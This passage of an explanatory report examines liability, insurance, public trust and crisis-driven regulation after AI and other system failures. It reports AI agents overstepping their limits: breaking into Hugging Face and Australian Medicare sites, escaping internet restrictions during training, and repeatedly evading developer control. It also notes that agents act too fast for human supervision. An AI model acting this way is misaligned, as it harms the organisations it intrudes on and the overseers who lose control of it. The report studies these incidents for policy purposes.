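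Contracts can require controls as well as shift losses between parties. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic's updated usage policy, in force since November 12, 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about individuals. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the human must have the authority to review and change the AI's recommendations. A deployer whose reviewers can only click "approve" might therefore break its contract with the developer and fail its own customers.

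### Can a company intend what its agent did?

AI agents create a further legal problem because they can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims with losses of at least $5,000 sue. But an agent has no intent in the usual legal sense, and the company running it may not know what the agent is doing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may not give a clear answer.

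English law has a similar difficulty. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit an offence by recklessly damaging a system, even without meaning to, but only if they know that the act is unauthorised. If the benefits office's agent found a password and used it to enter the housing office's records, staff at both offices might learn of it only afterwards.

Other areas of law handle this more easily. Dickinson Wright explains that American agency law treats a computer program as its user's tool, so a company can't avoid liability by claiming that the program acted alone. A contract can bind a company even if its software agreed to it without human review. A victim who can't prove intent can still argue that the company was negligent in running a risky agent without reasonable safeguards. A company's claim of ignorance becomes weaker after its agents have broken into one system.

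Cases have begun to reach American courts. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI disputes the claim and points to its published report on the incident, its decision to slow development, and a model it withheld. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The claims in both lawsuits are still allegations.

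Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want Congress to settle the question of intent with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. It would also apply parts of the existing hacking law to those who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

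It matters a great deal whether the final wording refers to a reckless agent or a reckless user. MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent, which would require a court to decide what it means for software to disregard a risk. Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, says users would be liable if they deploy agents "in a reckless way". This version would probably be easier to apply, because courts have long experience of judging whether people are reckless.

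"Reasonable safeguards" would also need a definition. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told a Senate hearing that agents often act too fast, and take too many actions, for people to supervise them in detail. Companies use other AI systems to monitor them. A court could hardly require a person to approve every step, but it might ask whether the company had limited what the agent could access.

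The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright described it on November 9, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help Murphy, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are bipartisan openings for AI laws in general, but their scope and timing are uncertain. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims over them.

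The Trump administration doesn't seem to favour exempting developers from liability either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies should be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Some American banks, meanwhile, are making customers responsible for unauthorised actions by third-party agents they have given access to their accounts. A nominee for a senior Treasury post declined to take a position on who should bear such a loss.

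### What insurers exclude

Organisations usually insure themselves against claims like these, but some policies now exclude those involving AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, issued optional AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another form excludes only personal and advertising injury.

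The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point. These filings don't show how many customers have the exclusions in their policies.

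Insurers can usually absorb one large loss or many unrelated small ones, but they are reasonably concerned that thousands of customers might rely on the same AI model and all make claims at once if it fails. They also have little past data for setting premiums.

Lawyers for policyholders reply that insurers have always covered negligence, whatever tools the negligent person used. They see no good reason for a policy to stop covering an accountant's error just because AI drafted the figures. They also argue that an exclusion for any use of AI could leave a customer with almost no cover, because so much office software now contains AI. American courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, require the insurer to prove that one applies, and resolve ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

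The benefits office could dispute whether ISO's exclusion applies. ISO defines generative AI by its ability to create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The agent's income estimates might fall outside that definition, but its debt letters probably fall within it. The office could argue that the estimate caused its loss, and the insurer could argue that the letters did. This dispute would not arise under Berkley's exclusion.

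Policyholders can also argue that if an insurer needed a new AI exclusion in 2026, its earlier policies must have covered AI. Insurers can answer that the exclusion only clarified what those policies already meant. An old policy may not help with an error that comes to light late, because professional liability insurance typically covers claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. An office that made an error in 2024 and received the claim in 2027 would have to rely on its 2027 policy, including any AI exclusion added since the error.

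## How does one failure damage reputation and public trust?

Compensation can settle a legal claim without restoring the trust of everyone who heard about the failure. A company may win back its customers with a better product. Trust in courts and public agencies is harder to repair, because they need people to accept even unfavorable decisions.

The Post Office scandal damaged both reputation and public trust. People kept buying stamps at the branches, but many of the convicted subpostmasters no longer trusted the courts enough to appeal. That was one of the government's reasons for asking Parliament to quash the convictions in 2024, a decision judges normally make.

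### Decisions without reasons

Public bodies often have a legal duty to explain their decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence for the decision. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes and court rulings impose one in particular situations. A claimant needs reasons to know what to dispute, and a tribunal needs them to check whether the body followed the law.

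The school district in Houston, Texas, had to stop using a statistical model to dismiss teachers because nobody could check its results. The model scored teachers on their pupils' test results, and the district could dismiss those with low scores. The company that supplied the model kept its formulas secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go ahead. He found that they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, but he did not find that the scores were wrong. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify, whether or not the scores were accurate.

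### Does one AI failure make people distrust other AI?

People seem to generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from an official's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky. Other experiments tested whether people would apply for benefits or trust another agency.

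| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely errors in another state's disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Likely errors in Social Security benefits (nationally representative sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Likely errors in fraud checks (technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
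| Reluctance to apply for family benefits (parents) | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Trust in another police department | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.13 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A d of 0.35 is fairly small. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had made no difference.

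Longoni and colleagues propose that the gap arises because people see algorithms as more like one another than human officials are. In one experiment, this perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. In another, the gap disappeared when participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

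Longoni and colleagues suggest that generalising from one agency's failure to another's may be unwarranted, because government agencies build or buy their systems separately. That argument was stronger when they made it. Two agencies may now use the same developer's language model, in which case a failure in one system is evidence about the other.

Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, they rated errors about as likely as when a person decided alone (4.30 against 4.60, a difference that could be due to chance). But the participants knew nothing about how well that person would check. The benefits office could gain the same trust by advertising human review, but would probably lose it once people found out that the reviewer has 43 seconds per case.

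Participants answered hypothetical questions minutes after reading a story, so their answers can't show how long distrust lasts or how many people would really give up a benefit they needed. The comparison is also a little artificial, since one official rarely miscalculates most of a state's benefits. A further experiment partly addresses this by comparing an algorithm with a company. Participants expected the failure to recur less at another company (4.21) than with another algorithm (5.14).

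But Longoni and colleagues also cite experiments in which people thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. Other participants felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. These results are compatible with Longoni and colleagues' own findings, because blaming an organisation for a past failure is different from predicting the next one. If both sets of findings hold outside the laboratory, an organisation that deploys a faulty system may escape some of the blame while other organisations' systems lose trust. It would then have too little reason to pay for controls.

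The kind of mistake also affects how much trust is lost. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and from its successes on tasks humans find hard. An office could therefore lose more trust over a misspelt name than over a subtle error in a benefit calculation, even though the calculation error does more harm.

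General surveys don't show distrust rising with each new failure. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Most of the rise came around the launch of ChatGPT, and the share then stayed flat during two years of publicised mistakes. People also use systems they distrust. In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it.

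### What share prices can show

In February 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a factual error. Microsoft had announced an AI version of its search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to a stronger competitor as much as to the error. By mid-May the shares were worth more than before the mistake.

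An event study tries to separate such effects. For each day, it subtracts the return that the wider market would predict from the company's actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share falls 5% on a day when the market's movement would predict a 1% fall, the abnormal return is −4%. Researchers add up these returns over a few days around the event and average them across many companies. The method needs many events, because one company's shares can easily move by a few per cent for unrelated reasons.

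Event studies of cyber incidents, which don't necessarily involve AI, show how fragile estimates of share-price damage can be. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) used newswire headlines to identify incidents at listed companies, and found abnormal returns that were significant at the 1% level with ordinary standard errors. With corrected standard errors, its result contradicted the consensus of earlier event studies. Data breaches and incidents at health companies were exceptions, and did particular damage. A large average fall in share prices after AI failures would need the same scrutiny before anyone treated it as a measure of reputational damage.

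### Cruise and the missing sentence

Cruise was General Motors' driverless-taxi company. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's system classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise intended to play regulators the full video, but connection problems sometimes prevented it. Nobody from Cruise told the regulators that the car had dragged the woman, because the company wanted the video to "speak for itself". Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the other driver. The investigators found no evidence that Cruise intended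 to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, mainly because it found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended its permit. Because safety was a separate ground, Cruise might have had its permits suspended even if it had disclosed everything. The later penalties are easier to attribute to the way Cruise handled the collision, since none was for the collision itself. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report.

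The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably only part of the reason.

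Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded in the meantime. That is some evidence against the idea that one failure discredits every similar system. But regulators had separate safety records for the two companies, whereas the participants in the experiments had only a news story.

### Deloitte's invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on benefits. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, contained an invented quotation from a judge and references to work that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first error he noticed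 was a reference to a book that a colleague had never written.

Some of the errors concerned Robodebt. The report misdescribed the test case the government conceded in 2019, and it gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against income averaging. A journalist told the department that the article argued against the kind of system it was cited to support.

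Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

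The two sides then disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte wrote in its letter that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. In correspondence the department published, a senior official replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. She demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because the report was not good enough and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The refund came to about 22% of the fee.

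Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, which may be true, since a false footnote doesn't change an analysis of computer code. But readers who find an invented source can't tell whether anyone checked the rest. When Deloitte updated the report's methodology in September 2025, it listed only the AI use the department had agreed to, not the use that had contributed to the false citations. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that staff had not followed its review processes. The report needed further corrections in February 2026.

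Similar errors appeared in other Deloitte reports. In a government report that cost nearly C$1.6 million, Deloitte cited an academic in Canada as an author of a paper that does not exist (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a report on merging three universities. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, one scenario in the report added costs of A$514 million and A$145 million to get A$399 million instead of A$659 million. This report did disclose that Deloitte had used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but this caution to readers did not correct the error.

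The state demanded the whole fee back and suspended Deloitte from most of its government contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The state still went ahead with its plan for the merger.

### When reputation can discipline an organisation

The threat of a bad reputation deters failures most effectively when outsiders can see a failure, know who caused it and take their business elsewhere. Deloitte's reports met all three conditions unusually well, because anyone can look up a footnote, the firm's name was on the cover and governments can hire other consultants. Even so, the first penalty was less than a quarter of one fee, and a second Australian report with similar faults appeared about a year later. The publicity didn't prevent a repeat, though two reports are too few to show whether Deloitte's error rate fell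 in between.

Whether a failure becomes public often depends on luck. Finance officials learned of the federal report's errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The government regularly reports breaches of its supplier code to the Senate, but according to a Department of Finance briefing, these reports cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, so they would not have included a breach under the A$440,000 contract.

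Investors also see only some of the failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identifies 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016, and its title refers to 1,901 that provide information about companies' disclosures to US investors. Many organisations that use AI, including benefits offices and police forces, have no shareholders who could sell their shares.

Benefit claimants and criminal defendants can't switch to another provider. Longoni and colleagues point out that people can't choose whether a person or an algorithm works out their unemployment benefit, only whether to apply. Not applying hurts the claimant but can save the benefits office money. If the office caused enough distrust to stop 1,000 eligible households from claiming £400 a month, it would pay out £400,000 less each month.

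Voters and courts can punish a public agency, but they usually act late. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal nearly four years after a lawyer inside the tax authority advised the agency to compensate parents.

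## When has a crisis forced controls on a complex system, and did they work?

A single disaster can lead to new controls after years of complaints and court cases have failed. Three well-documented examples are the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the 2003 North American blackout, and the 2010 Flash Crash in American share prices. None involved AI, although ordinary software contributed to the blackout and the crash.

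### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, water pumps failed at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't know that cooling water was escaping. Because of another gauge, they believed the reactor had plenty of water, and they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

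The plant had a licence and a federal regulator, but both controls had gaps. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, found that companies applying for a licence only had to analyse accidents in which one thing went wrong. The NRC also collected a vast amount of information from working plants but did not systematically look for patterns in it, and it missed an important one. In 1977 a reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio had begun to lose water in a similar way, and an operator closed a backup valve in time. According to *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history by J. Samuel Walker, neither the NRC nor the reactor's manufacturer gave other plants an effective warning.

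The NRC stopped issuing licences for new plants while it decided what to change, and began allowing limited operation again in February 1980. It installed direct telephone lines to every plant, opened an office to analyse operating data and tightened the training rules. From August 1980 it refused to license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. President Carter's staff backed 38 of the Kemeny Commission's 44 recommendations but rejected the most radical, to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

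The industry moved faster than the government. Within two weeks of the accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities formed a committee. They feared that a serious accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others, and they wanted to keep the NRC out of their management. The committee created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, and it started work in January 1980. The Kemeny Commission already called INPO "recently created" in its October 1979 report, so the industry can't have set it up in response to that report.

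The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. By then INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20, including staff on loan from other companies' plants, spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and analysis. Each site got a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a grade of 5 meant a shutdown. Each year, INPO's president privately revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives together, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

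Companies also faced financial and legal pressure to cooperate with INPO. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to plants with top grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the NRC.

This combination could still be slow. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work. The NRC didn't shut the plant until 1987. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

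Walker reports consistent improvement across the industry after the mid-1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns, fewer failures of safety systems and lower radiation doses for workers. Plants ran at 50–60% of capacity in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time and operators were gaining experience. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether its inspections predicted which plants would improve.

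Serious accidents are too rare to settle the question, but they provide some evidence. By a rough count, large American plants had run for about 450 reactor-years before the accident and have run for more than 4,000 since, without another meltdown. If the true rate had stayed at one meltdown per 450 reactor-years, the chance of having none in the later period would be about 1 in 7,000. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true rate had always been one per 4,000 reactor-years, there would have been about an 11% chance of at least one meltdown in the early period and a 37% chance of none in the later one. Safety probably improved, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

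### The blackout of 2003

Shortly after 2 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The operators didn't know this, and took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall, and each line shut off automatically. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. A regional organisation was also supposed to watch the grid, but an analyst there had turned off part of its monitoring to fix a problem and forgotten to turn it back on.

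Soon after 4 p.m., the failures began to spread faster than anyone could respond, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded in its final report that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout. That is between 2% and 3% of the demand that eventually lost power. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

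The grid already had reliability standards. After a blackout in 1965, the industry had founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. FirstEnergy had broken several, but the standards were voluntary and NERC could not fine anyone.

The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 allowed federal regulators to make NERC's standards binding, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007. Companies then faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

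The results are mixed. Trees growing into major power lines, one of the direct causes of the 2003 blackout, now rarely cause outages. Operators' poor awareness of the state of the grid was harder to fix. In September 2011 a switching error in Arizona set off a blackout that left 2.7 million customers without power, many of them in San Diego, and federal investigators again found that operators couldn't see enough of what was happening on neighbouring systems.

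The binding standards also did little about dangers that had not contributed to the 2003 blackout. After power plants in Texas froze in February 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting them against cold, but plants did not have to comply. In February 2021, plants and gas supplies froze again. More than 4.5 million homes lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Binding federal standards for cold weather took effect in 2023, twelve years after the investigators' recommendation.

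### The Flash Crash, and trouble from the halts that followed

On May 6, 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two federal market regulators, the program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored both price and time. As high-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. (The exchange disputed how much this one seller mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day.)

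The Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% before it began to recover. A 1988 reform, made after the crash of 1987, allowed exchanges to stop the whole market, but only if the Dow fell by 10%. No rule covered a collapse in individual shares on all exchanges at once, and some shares sold for a penny. The futures market had an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds, and prices there started to recover soon after trading resumed.

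Five weeks later, on June 10, regulators approved a new control. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange would halt trading in them for five minutes. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced this with a system called limit up-limit down, which rejects trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading halts.

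On August 24, 2015, these halts worsened a fall in the market. Share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and its price normally stays close to their value because professional traders buy the fund when it trades below that value and sell it when it trades above. They can only do this if they know what the shares are worth.

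Suppose a fund holds one share in each of ten companies, each worth $10, and exchanges have halted trading in three of them. If those three could reopen up to 20% lower, the fund could be worth anything from $94 to $100. A cautious trader might offer $92. Anyone who needs to sell has to accept that price, which takes the fund outside its permitted price band and halts trading in it too. Some funds fell by a third or more that morning, far more than the shares they held. When prices began to recover, the bands also blocked trades that would have returned them to normal.

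The exchanges then changed how trading restarts after a halt. In March 2020, when the pandemic caused severe falls, market-wide halts took effect four times in ten days, and trading resumed each time without the problems of 2015. Central banks were also supporting the markets that month, so the halts were only part of the reason.

After its stock market crashed in 2015, China introduced a similar control, a rule that closed the market for the day if prices fell by 7%. The rule took effect in January 2016 and closed the market twice in four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the rule stopped trading. Regulators then suspended it.

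A halt can do similar damage outside finance. If the benefits office stopped its AI system while the housing office's software was still reading its income estimates automatically, that software might treat a missing income as zero. The benefits office would need to know who depends on the system before it could stop it safely.

### AI agents in 2026

In 2026 AI agents run by their own developers entered other organisations' systems without permission. The most severe case OpenAI has identified was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.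 Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but found no effect on its other models, applications or software packages.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data in Australia reached three government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, it obtained both public information and private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI didn't notice until August, and told the government in September through a public e-mail inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach as minor.

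Both cases are evidence of weak limits and slow detection at a developer. In the Australian case, a company with unusual expertise took about two months to notice what its own agent had done. Neither case shows what happens when an organisation comes to depend on AI, because no business or agency had built these agents into its daily work. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the models that attacked Hugging Face. The models that entered the Australian sites were in training.

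OpenAI's first major response was to pause part of its training for two weeks in August and delay its largest planned training run, which it started on August 28, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 20, an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

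OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a model protects the public from that model, but the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian sites did so before any release, so OpenAI also needs controls on its own training and testing.

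On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the group as more focused on American leadership in AI than on regulation.

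The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power to compel companies. It confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it issued subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas can force the companies to reveal what happened, but they don't require any particular safeguard.

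Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, and California filed its own case in November. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to SDPnoticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*.

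Australia has come closest to creating new national rules in response to the incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said that staff could now stop training if a model misused the internet, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report their findings.

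On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. Some are worded cautiously. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and another concerns options for a new criminal offence. HeadTopics described the outcome more firmly, as a decision to introduce mandatory standards, a regulator and penalties. The government did not publish the review's findings. Emails and texts released later that month revealed delays and worries among officials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

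The Australian government had planned to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of 2026 and expected parliament to pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. By the start of December, none of these American or Australian responses had put a new legal duty on AI developers.

### Did the crises cause the reforms?

Reform followed each of the three earlier crises, but much of it was already under way or on paper.

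| Crisis | What came before | Main new control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC inspectors stationed at plants, authorised in 1977 | INPO inspections and stricter NRC rules | 9 months until INPO began work |
| Blackout, August 2003 | Official advice in 1998 to make grid standards binding | Binding grid standards | 46 months |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Halts for the whole market since 1988 | Halts for individual shares | 5 weeks |
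| AI agent incidents, June–September 2026 | Illinois' AI audit law, signed on July 6, 2026 | Australian legislation, planned for 2027 | Not yet in force |

The 2003 blackout is the clearest case of a crisis getting an old proposal adopted. In 1998, after two large blackouts in the West, an expert panel advised the US energy secretary to make grid standards mandatory. Congress considered the idea for years without passing it, and the 2003 blackout probably won it the votes it needed. Similarly, the Three Mile Island accident sped up existing plans for a United Nations programme of reactor safety reviews, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes*.

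But having a plan only partly explains how fast a reform arrives. Congress had a proposal ready in 2003 and still needed two years, because the reform required a new law and Congress had tied it to a large energy bill. The SEC, by contrast, could approve trading halts under its existing powers, and the exchanges already knew how to stop trading.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's new audit law days before AI agents attacked a company in the summer of 2026, so the attack did not prompt the law. A reader who knew only that both dated from that summer might easily connect them, but close dates alone don't show that a crisis led to a control.

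Some warnings changed very little. The incident at Davis-Besse could have led to safer reactors two years before Three Mile Island, but the operator reacted so quickly that people outside the industry had little reason to care. Texas had winter blackouts in 2011 and much worse ones in 2021. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress and the industry made tankers safer but did too little about the risks of drilling in deep water, according to the National Commission. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded at a deepwater well in 2010. A crisis seems to draw attention to the specific thing that failed, even when the underlying weakness is more general.

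Major controls can also come without a disaster. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and no single accident prompted it. In the 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the "millennium bug", a fault in older software that stored years as two digits. The deadline was fixed, and engineers could demonstrate the fault in advance. Few serious failures followed, but countries that had prepared less also had few, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

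Like Challenger and Robodebt, these crises are famous, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to reform. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a crisis can make a reform happen sooner, especially if somebody has already worked out the details and an existing body has the power to act.

### What makes a control outlast the crisis?

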